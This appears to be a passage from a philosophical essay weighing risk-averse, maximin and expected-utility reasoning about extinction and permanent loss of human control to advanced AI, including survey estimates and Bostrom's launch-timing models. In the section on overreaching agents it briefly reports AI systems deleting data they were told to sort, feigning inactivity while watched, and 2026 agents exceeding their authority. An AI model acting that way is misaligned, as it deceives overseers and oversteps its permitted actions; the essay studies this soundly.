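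The result comes mostly from how the rule treats a very small chance of something very good. The function p¹·⁵ divides the weight of the happy future by more than 300, but increases the weight of the miserable one by only half. If the two futures had probabilities of 50 and 0.5 per cent, still a ratio of a hundred to one, the donor would need a risk function of about p⁷·⁷ before preventing extinction looked harmful. In her work on climate change, Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, which corresponds to about p²·⁶. So a reasonably cautious person can reject Pettigrew's conclusion if they think a very good future is fairly likely, or if they deny that the worst future is as bad as the best is good. With p¹·⁵, preventing extinction becomes worthwhile again if the happy future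 is three times as valuable as he assumes.

Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject longtermists' ethical assumptions, but he remains agnostic.

### Whether one person's caution binds another

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by adding that people who choose for a group should combine its members' risk attitudes, giving extra weight to the more cautious. He imagines a hiker leading a roped party up a mountain in bad weather. She cannot consult the others, but knows that a few of them would rather go down than risk serious injury for the view. He thinks she should descend. On this principle, even a donor who is comfortable with risk should choose cautiously on humanity's behalf, because most people dislike risk and future people probably will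 too.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the hiker's duty differently. Most people would say that she should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. The need for consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a promising but risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that we can infer what is good for a person from that person's risk attitude. If it is only a personal view about how to pursue one's goals, other people have little reason to adopt it unless they are acting as that person's representative.

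Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method does not respect people's risk attitudes. There are two ways to combine risk and welfare for a group. One is to work out how good an option is for each person, using that person's risk attitude, and then add up the results. The other, which Pettigrew uses, is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply a shared risk attitude to the totals. In an example from Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or take a gamble that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. If both use the risk function p², the gamble is worth 1.25 to each, so both refuse it. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, against 4 for the safe option, so anyone who looks only at totals will impose it on them, however cautious the risk function applied to those totals.

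Pettigrew replies that people who choose for others must justify to them the risk attitude they use, but not necessarily the choice itself. A utilitarian can tell Asa and Bea that the aim was to maximise total welfare, and that because utilitarianism leaves open which risk attitude to use, the utilitarian used theirs. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because the utilitarian would have chosen the gamble under any risk attitude, so using theirs made no difference to how they were treated. He adds that if only good outcomes matter morally, nothing requires a utilitarian to give other people's risk attitudes a special role. That requirement must come from an ideal of respect for persons, which would surely also count against overriding what both Asa and Bea want.

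Mogensen is right that this reply loses most of what made the hiker's case persuasive. The other hikers would hardly be satisfied to hear that their leader had used their risk attitudes to reach a decision they all opposed.

### People who may never live

Respecting each person's risk attitude seems to require the first method, which works out how good an option is for each possible person and then adds up those values. Mogensen argues that this sum is undefined when a choice affects who will exist. An option's value for a person depends on their welfare in every possible outcome, and they have no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist.

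Mogensen considers three ways to repair it. One is to count only people who are certain to exist, but this leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future. Another is to give non-existence a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do. He finds it no more believable that someone who never exists could have a level of welfare than that logic could have a temperature.

The third is to evaluate each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, and then apply the risk-weighted rule across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this with an example by Timothy Luke Williamson in which three states are equally likely, everyone uses p², and options G and H differ only in the third state.

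| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 under G | State 3 under H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists | 1 |

H seems at least as good as G, since it only adds a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so its value is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method treats them together. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These sum to 5.25, so the value of H is 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56. The method ranks H below G only because Csaba's existence changes how it groups the states.

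Mogensen says he knows of no principle that respects people's risk attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. He does not prove that none exists, but his conclusion leaves Pettigrew without support for a duty to be cautious on behalf of future people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a separate difficulty. A choice can affect future people's risk attitudes as well as their identities. Suppose a woman can have a child now who will grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child who will grow up bold and is certain to have a satisfactory life. By the cautious child's standards she should have waited, and by the bold child's standards she should not have, so under the rule, whichever child she has, she should have had the other.

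If she judges each option only by the attitude of the child it would produce, she may have to choose an option that is slightly worse in every outcome. Suppose her child has the same even chance of a happy or unhappy life wherever they live, but growing up in the city makes children bold and growing up in the suburbs makes them cautious. The gamble looks better by a bold child's standards, so she would have to choose the city even if both the happy life and the unhappy life were slightly worse there.

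These objections count against making everyone adopt future people's caution. They do not apply to a donor who is personally risk-averse, accepts total hedonism and agrees with Pettigrew's numbers.

### When caution counts against survival

Even that donor may have no good reason to support extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people can reduce the risk of a long miserable future directly, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in that risk, it is better to raise the chance of happy or middling futures than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to hasten extinction could also fail or backfire. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that the movement will fail because it would need everyone's cooperation. More forceful methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could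 leave the survivors miserable, and advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing it. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not deny that extinction sooner might be better than later if those were the only options.

They also show that risk aversion can undermine a familiar reason for keeping humanity going, that survivors could prevent disasters elsewhere. In their example, civilisations on two planets have a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias, and otherwise both become utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet 0. Someone who uses p² values the gamble on one planet at −2, so they would prefer that planet empty. If humanity waits before dying out, it has an even chance of developing the means to stop civilisation on the other planet too. Yet the same person values waiting at −15.5 and immediate extinction at −2, because waiting adds a middling outcome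 that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

Maximin can be more extreme than Pettigrew's rule. With the values he assigns to outcomes, all three of the donor's options, including doing nothing, could end in the miserable future, so maximin ranks them equally. But if some act were certain to cause a quick and painless extinction, maximin would select it, however unlikely the miserable future was. Rawls would not have used maximin here, since extinction is hardly a satisfactory minimum.

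Caution therefore favours survival only if extinction is among the worst outcomes people could face. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species will probably reverse eventually, and that the strongest reasons to prolong it come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A person who cares about those projects may consider extinction much worse than a total hedonist would.

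The difference matters for AI safety because some measures might save lives without preserving human control. Suppose a safeguard replaces a 1 per cent chance of peaceful extinction with a 0.9 per cent chance of survival under human control and a 0.1 per cent chance of survival in misery. By the totals in the first table, the safeguard is worth about 47 billion units, so someone maximising expected total utility should adopt it. Someone following maximin should reject it if misery was not possible before. A cautious person could more easily accept a safeguard that kept people in control, because people could then correct whatever might make survival worse than extinction.

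## Whether loss of control to AI meets the conditions for maximin

Rawls developed his conditions for using maximin within a theory of justice, but the philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks they can also guide decisions about dangers such as climate change. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he uses them to sharpen the precautionary principle, whose official versions are vague. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the Rio Declaration of 1992 rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and calls for precautions, but it does not specify how much people should give up to take them.

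Gardiner argues that people should use maximin if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. These conditions come from Rawls. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. In his example, one offer leads to either 100 dollars or a bullet, and another to either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the chances would be foolhardy to take the first offer for another 50 dollars.

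The condition about gains makes this principle fairly modest. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a more demanding version, which prioritizes avoiding catastrophe even when accepting the risk could bring substantial benefits. The difference matters for AI because the possible benefits are very large.

Loss of control to AI most clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Human extinction, or permanent misery under machines that nobody can correct, is at least as bad as anything Rawls had in mind. Some people might accept a comfortable life without control, but nobody who gives up control can be sure that life will be comfortable.

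### What the surveys and forecasts measure

The best-known estimates come from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

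That wording is close to permanent loss of human control, although a respondent might not count a comfortable loss as "severe". Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Although 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from machines with human-level abilities were more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

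Other groups give very different answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard University in 2026 gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the discussion began, but they had chosen to attend an event about the danger and were answering a slightly different question.

Experts also disagree among themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 prominent people's estimates of the probability of "doom", which run from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's is 20 per cent, more than 2,000 times LeCun's. Differences in definition explain some of the disagreement, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, but they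 can hardly account for a factor of 2,000. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that experts disagree about whether a loss of control is even plausible.

Agreement would not necessarily be reassuring either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the survey question, typically answered about 10 per cent. But the models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include many discussions of this question, so their answers are far from independent.

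Forecasting panels often ask about nearer events, which people can later check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Most citizens would then lose power to other people rather than to machines, and they might regain it. The forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its AI model Mythos. Some took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and expected governments to impose restrictions early. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

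Some published forecasts are easy to misread. The average expert on the Institute's panel, LEAP, expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. One report's wording made this look like a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

### Imprecise probabilities or none

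The chooser needs a separate probability of disaster for each option, but the survey respondents estimated how likely a disaster is given whatever course they expect people to take. In the three-option example, the probability of losing control is 0.20 if people build now and 0.05 if they delay. A respondent who accepted those numbers and thought the two courses equally likely would answer 0.125, which is not the probability for either option. A respondent who expected governments to forbid the technology might answer close to zero and still think it extremely dangerous.

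In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers are ever without probabilities. He calls fundamental uncertainty "deep uncertainty" and considers it incoherent in practical policymaking. He relies partly on the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone pays 60 for a ticket worth 100 if an AI system proves safe, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it does not. They have spent 120 and will get back 100. People can avoid such losses by giving the two possibilities probabilities that add up to one, or by declining to bet. Phillips-Robins replies that governments cannot decline, since doing nothing about a danger is itself a bet.

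Phillips-Robins is right that governments can't avoid choosing, but a choice need not reflect any particular probability. The street trader had to choose too, and worked indoors, which an expected utility maximiser would not have done at any probability of rain. Phillips-Robins also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Phillips-Robins answers that the remedy for bad estimates is to make better ones. That works for dangers that people can study through repeated cases, such as floods, but nobody can ever check estimates of a permanent loss of control against a record of past cases.

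Still, poor estimates give some information about the probabilities. With the original utilities, delay has a higher expected utility than forgoing the technology if the probability of losing control despite the delay is below about 56 per cent. If we treat the 11 individual estimates as estimates of that probability, eight are below this limit, so these eight people could recommend the same option despite their disagreements. If losing control has a utility of −1,000, the limit is 4.6 per cent, and only LeCun's estimate is below it. At −500, the limit is about 8.5 per cent. Delay would then have the higher expected utility at the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent, and forgoing would have the higher one at their mean of 16.2 per cent.

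Gardiner's condition is met when probability estimates are either impossible to make or extremely insecure, so loss of control to AI meets it. But someone with insecure estimates doesn't have to ignore them. Maxmin expected utility, for example, can use evidence that narrows the range of probabilities, whereas maximin would give the same answer even after a century of successful safety research.

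### What overreaching agents can show

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) suggests a way to narrow the range in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the law and national security publication Lawfare. He divides the path to extinction into three steps. People develop AI that is more capable than they are, they fail to align it with human goals, and it then displaces them as people have displaced other species. He thinks each step has precedents. Machines already outperform people at chess and Go. One AI system, assigned to sort data quickly, deleted the data, and another pretended to be inactive while researchers watched it. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. One can estimate a probability for each step, given the steps before it, and multiply the three.

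These precedents make the danger credible, but they don't yield a precise estimate. If each step could have a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the product could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.729. This range extends both above and below the 56 per cent limit.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents exceeded their authority, are evidence about the second step. They show that systems in actual use can pursue a task by unauthorised means and that measures to contain them can fail, but not how likely such a failure is to become permanent. For the failure to be permanent, a system would have to keep people from ever correcting it, even after they had noticed the problem. In 2026, people could still investigate what the agents had done and restrict them.

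Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a very capable system will seriously exceed its authority, a 10 per cent chance that people will then be unable to stop it, and a 20 per cent chance that they will then never regain control. The probability of a permanent loss of control is then 1 per cent. If the incidents persuade this person that serious overreach is certain, the probability doubles to 2 per cent. If they also lower this person's estimate of the chance that people will be unable to stop the system from 10 to 5 per cent, the probability returns to 1 per cent.

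That second inference is weaker than the first, because the agents that people managed to stop were less capable than the systems that cause most concern. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret, because people may be using more agents, and developers that investigate carefully will find more cases. The incidents therefore help show that loss of control to AI is a realistic possibility, as Gardiner requires, much more than they help estimate the probability of permanent loss.

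### Who could be content without advanced AI

Using maximin also requires people to care little about what they would gain above the guaranteed minimum. In the technology example, that minimum is life without very advanced AI. The gravely ill woman has a utility of 30 if people forgo the technology and 82 if they delay it successfully, so delay is better for her if the chance of losing control is below about 63 per cent. For the young man, whose utilities are 50 and 98, the limit is about 49 per cent. A prosperous person in good health might have utilities of 90 and 95, which put the limit at about 5 per cent, and only this person comes close to meeting the condition.

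According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition of caring little about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The ill woman could then meet the condition even if she cared a great deal about a cure. But this interpretation gives avoiding the loss lexical priority, so it has all the difficulties of that rule.

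In climate ethics, defenders of precaution often argue that the minimum it guarantees is acceptable because precautions only cost money. Catriona McKinnon compares two worst cases: "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions they turn out not to have needed, and "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no precautions and the climate becomes barely survivable. She argues that Rawls's concern for the worst-off, extended to later generations, requires avoiding the second case even if nobody knows its probability. Unneeded precautions against AI could do worse than waste money, since people might die of diseases that a safe system would have helped to cure. Losing control for good could still be worse than that, but those deaths would make it hard to claim that precaution gives up little of value.

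Simon Caney defends strict climate policies on the grounds that they need not violate anyone's human rights if affluent people bear the cost. He also objects to taking the risk because the affluent would receive nearly all the benefits while the poor would suffer most of the harm. Forgoing advanced AI would burden more than the affluent, because everyone would go without its medical benefits. But the affluent could make the minimum better for everyone else, since many people die of diseases that doctors can already treat. A world that gave up very advanced AI could also keep its narrower systems. If such measures raised the utility of forgoing advanced AI from 40 to 80, the acceptable chance of losing control through delay would fall from 56 to 11 per cent. Whether the minimum is acceptable therefore depends partly on what else people are willing to do.

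In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) doubt that Rawls's conditions can guide real policy at all. They criticise Henry Shue, who used the conditions to argue for rapid cuts in emissions. Rawls could let a single chooser stand for everybody because he designed the original position so that all the parties face the same decision. Real governments face different decisions, and their options are poorly defined. A government that pursues strict climate policies may lose an election to opponents who abandon them, or its polluting industries may move abroad. They add that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, so even the cautious option is uncertain.

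The lack of a single chooser may be an even greater problem for AI. Suppose one country forgoes the technology and another builds it immediately. In state 1, where people keep control even if someone builds now, the cautious country might eventually share the benefits and get a utility of 85. In states 2 and 3, it loses control along with everyone else and gets 0. Its worst outcome is therefore 0 whether or not it forgoes the technology, so maximin gives it no reason to forgo it. Maximin favours forgoing only if humanity decides together, or if the cautious countries can stop everyone else from building.

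### A disaster that advanced AI would prevent

Even if all countries acted together, they might not be safe. Buchak criticises the strong precautionary principle for ignoring that every policy carries some risk of harm. Suppose that in a fourth state, some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, strikes unless advanced AI exists to prevent it. In this state, people keep control of the AI whether they build it now or later, and the disaster is as bad as losing control for ever.

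| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst outcome | Second-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Every option now has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. One could break the tie by comparing second-worst outcomes. Delay then ranks first, with 90, compared with 40 for forgoing and 0 for building now.

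This method of breaking ties is less reliable than it looks because the second-worst outcome, unlike the worst, depends on how finely we divide the states. If we divide state 3 into losing control suddenly and losing it gradually, delay has two outcomes of 0. Its second-worst outcome falls from 90 to 0, below forgoing's 40, so forgoing wins. If we also divide state 4 into a pandemic and a war, forgoing has two outcomes of 0 as well. We would then have to compare third-worst outcomes, and delay would win again.

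The timing of the disaster also matters. If it strikes before the delay ends, delay has a utility of 0 in state 4. Delay's second-worst outcome is then 0, so forgoing wins, even though neither option prevents this disaster.

Exact ties are also unlikely. If the other disaster would leave a few survivors with some chance of rebuilding, it might have a utility of 1 instead of 0. Maximin would then select forgoing advanced AI, however likely state 4 was. If the disaster were slightly worse than losing control, with a utility of −1, maximin would reject forgoing it and rank the other two options equally. Whether maximin permits humanity ever to build advanced AI would therefore depend on a difference between two catastrophes that is too small for anyone to measure.

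Someone maximising expected utility has to compare the probabilities of the two disasters instead. Suppose both have a utility of −1,000, and let p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities of states 3 and 4. Delay is then better than forgoing if

1,090p₃ < 50 + 1,040p₄.

If state 4 is impossible, p₃ must be below 4.6 per cent, as before. If state 4 has a probability of 5 per cent, the limit rises to 9.4 per cent. These estimates may be poor, but they are at least relevant to the decision.

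### How plausible a disaster has to be

One might suspect that anyone could make up a disaster like state 4 whenever an argument needed one. The philosopher Neil Manson used this possibility against what he called the catastrophe principle, under which people should take precautions whenever an activity might, for all they know, lead to catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) compares his objection to a reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against eternal punishment. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, any precaution might itself, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe in the long run, so people should, under the catastrophe principle, both take the precaution and avoid it.

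Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude such cases, but defenders of precaution have to explain what counts as realistic. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* discusses a version that applies only if there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could cause a catastrophe. David Resnik similarly asks for scientific arguments that make a threat plausible, such as an analogy with known cases, and says a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen.

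Permanent loss of control meets both standards. The mechanism is that a system pursuing a goal may have reason to prevent people from changing that goal, and leading researchers take the danger seriously. State 4 seems to meet them as well. People could release a pathogen that spreads faster than existing methods can produce a vaccine, and a more capable system might design the vaccine in time. Phillips-Robins uses AI as an example of a technology that could lead to catastrophe whether or not we develop it, because it might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity.

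A stricter threshold might still exclude state 4 while keeping state 3. State 4 requires a disaster severe enough to end humanity's prospects, and one that only advanced AI could prevent. If the first condition has a probability of 2 per cent, and the second has a probability of 10 per cent given the first, state 4 has a probability of 0.2 per cent. A rule that ignored states below 1 per cent would exclude it but keep state 3, at 5 per cent, so maximin would again select forgoing. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, both states would count, and maximin would rank the options equally.

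Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can set such a threshold without the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. Different dangers may also need different thresholds. He suggests that a 0.01 per cent risk of a nuclear power plant accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001 per cent risk that a new pathogen will escape from a laboratory might not. Anyone with probabilities precise enough to set all these thresholds could use them to compare costs and benefits directly. Turner and Hartzell similarly point out that if a threat counts only when there is strong scientific evidence for it, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it.

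These objections are stronger against a numerical threshold than against a requirement for some evidence. A government can reject a threat without calculating its probability if nobody has described how it could happen. But a requirement that weak won't remove state 4.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the threshold should fall as the possible damage rises. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. He regards this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from technology that could threaten the whole species. By contrast, NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in every 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100.

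Price uses this comparison mainly to criticise people who dismiss the danger from AI without strong evidence that it is negligible. He is right that a danger of this size deserves investigation even if it is improbable. But the same reasoning applies to state 4, which would be just as bad. A chance of 0.2 per cent is 20,000 times his limit, so a threshold low enough to include one catastrophe also includes the other. His principle is a good guide to which dangers to study, but not to which one to accept if every option carries one.

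### Maximin as a rule for regulators

Tokson nevertheless recommends maximin for AI regulation. He is replying to *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson points out that governments already regulate risks from pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and that a government that waited for them might act too late. This is a good reason to regulate under uncertainty, but a government can do so without adopting maximin.

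His evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He says that a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey, the share who did so varied with the wording of the question and was at most a bare majority.

Tokson's two main claims are in some tension. He defends maximin because nobody can quantify the danger precisely, but he also argues that experts can estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Both claims can be true if the estimates are rough. But rough estimates are a reason to consider a range of probabilities, whereas maximin would ignore the estimates. He even accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers thought its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits, though maximin doesn't allow that comparison.

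Maximin does not support most of the measures Tokson has in mind either. He approves of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to meet basic safety standards. Such a law might make catastrophe much less likely without making it impossible. Since the worst outcome would be the same with or without the law, maximin gives no reason to pass it. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, where no available policy rules out the worst case.

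In some cases, maximin counts against a precaution. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. If people treat the lake and it dies anyway, the total is −17, so maximin selects leaving it alone, even if the treatment would probably work. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. By the same reasoning, a safety law with a downside of 1 would have a worst outcome of −1, compared with 0 for no law. Tokson would surely not accept that as an argument against the law.

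Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four situations in which it might be attractive. In one, the worst outcome is fairly probable. In another, it is improbable but so bad that eliminating it is worthwhile on average. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions in both of these situations. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, which might describe AI if any system that could resist correction for a week could also resist it for good. The fourth is fundamental uncertainty.

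Even in these last two situations, Sunstein sees a difficulty if eliminating the danger would be very costly or would remove very large gains. He also warns against neglecting "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes whose probability is low or unknown, which he thinks may mirror the worst cases. This warning applies directly to forgoing advanced AI, because someone who takes a small chance of disaster seriously has no obvious reason to ignore an equally small chance of ending most disease. But a miracle missed this century may still be possible later, so missing one is not quite symmetrical with permanently losing control.

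Sunstein's view fits the evidence about AI better than Tokson's. The danger is credible, some of its outcomes are unacceptable, and estimates of its probability are very unreliable. But many people would have good reason to want more than life without advanced AI would offer, and forgoing it might expose them to a different kind of catastrophe. The case for using maximin to decide whether to build advanced AI is therefore weak, even for someone who accepts all of Rawls's conditions for using it.

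Maximin is more reasonable for some smaller decisions. Suppose a health service can buy a system that only recommends treatments to doctors, or a slightly more efficient one that can also act on its own across computer networks. The first has a utility of 88. The second has a utility of 90 if people keep control of it and 0 if they permanently lose control, and nobody can say how likely that loss is. The second system would add very little, and choosing the first doesn't expose anyone to another disaster. Maximin selects the first system, and so does expected utility unless the chance of losing control is below about 2 per cent. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) draws on navigation to argue that people take many kinds of precaution, which can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Refusing to give a system powers that add little to its usefulness could be one such precaution, and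 people can adopt it without deciding whether to forgo advanced AI.

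## What expected-utility models recommend on advanced AI

Someone who compares expected utilities instead of using maximin still has to decide whose lives to count, what people would lose in a disaster, and how much extra wealth or extra years of life are worth. Published models of advanced AI differ in these assumptions, and their recommendations vary widely. In one, launching a superintelligent system is better than never launching it even if it has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, while in another a 0.3 per cent chance is too high. All of them start from a given probability of disaster and don't address the dispute over whether anyone has such a probability.

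### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent a year. With a constant annual risk of death m, life expectancy is 1/m, which here is about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

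(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

This limit is so high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67 per cent. Even 33 per cent is well above the median estimate of 5 per cent in the survey of AI researchers.

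The calculation values every year of life equally, including a person's thousandth. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore also sets the utility of x years at x¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), with the curvature γ at 0.26, a typical value from studies in health economics. Someone with this curvature would gamble on doubling their remaining life only if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. But the highest acceptable risk from launching falls only from 97 to 93 per cent.

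A higher curvature would change the limit much more. The limit is about 30 per cent with γ at 0.9, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, so a figure based on how people value ordinary lifespans is weak evidence of how they should value this gamble.

### How long to wait

People may also be able to delay a launch and use the time to make it safer. Suppose that the risk is p₀ today and falls by the same fraction g each year, so that after t years it is p₀e⁻ʳᵗ, where r = −ln(1 − g). If m₀ is the annual risk of death before the launch and m₁ the risk after a successful one, life expectancy is

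E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, p* is about 19 per cent. At that level of risk, waiting another year would make the launch about 2 percentage points safer, but deaths during the wait would roughly offset the gain. Bostrom's formula gives the following waits, in years.

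| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly falls at all, they die waiting for little reduction in risk. The recommended wait is also sensitive to the estimate of the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended wait is eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and nine years for one of 50 per cent.

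Bostrom then changes other assumptions. In the next table, the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Wait if the risk is 20% today | Wait if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 0 | 6.7 years |
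| Curvature is 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years of life are far in the future, while the risk of dying at the launch is near. A better life after success favours launching sooner, since each year of delay then postpones something more valuable. Concave utility restores some caution, but not enough to extend the recommended delay from years to decades.

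Safety progress may also be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a system capable of superhuman work exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. Suppose such a system has a risk of 20 per cent, and safety work reduces the risk at an annual rate of 90 per cent for three months, 50 per cent for the next year and 10 per cent after that. In the simplest version of the model, people should wait through both fast periods and launch after 15 months, when the risk has fallen to 5.6 per cent. Bostrom therefore suggests going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building such a system quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely.

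If people can test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results. In one version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers it to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. Testing helps only if those in charge would postpone a launch after a failure.

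Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy. A pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends when competitors catch up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which would be too short for the 15-month pause in the example.

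### Priority for people with little time left

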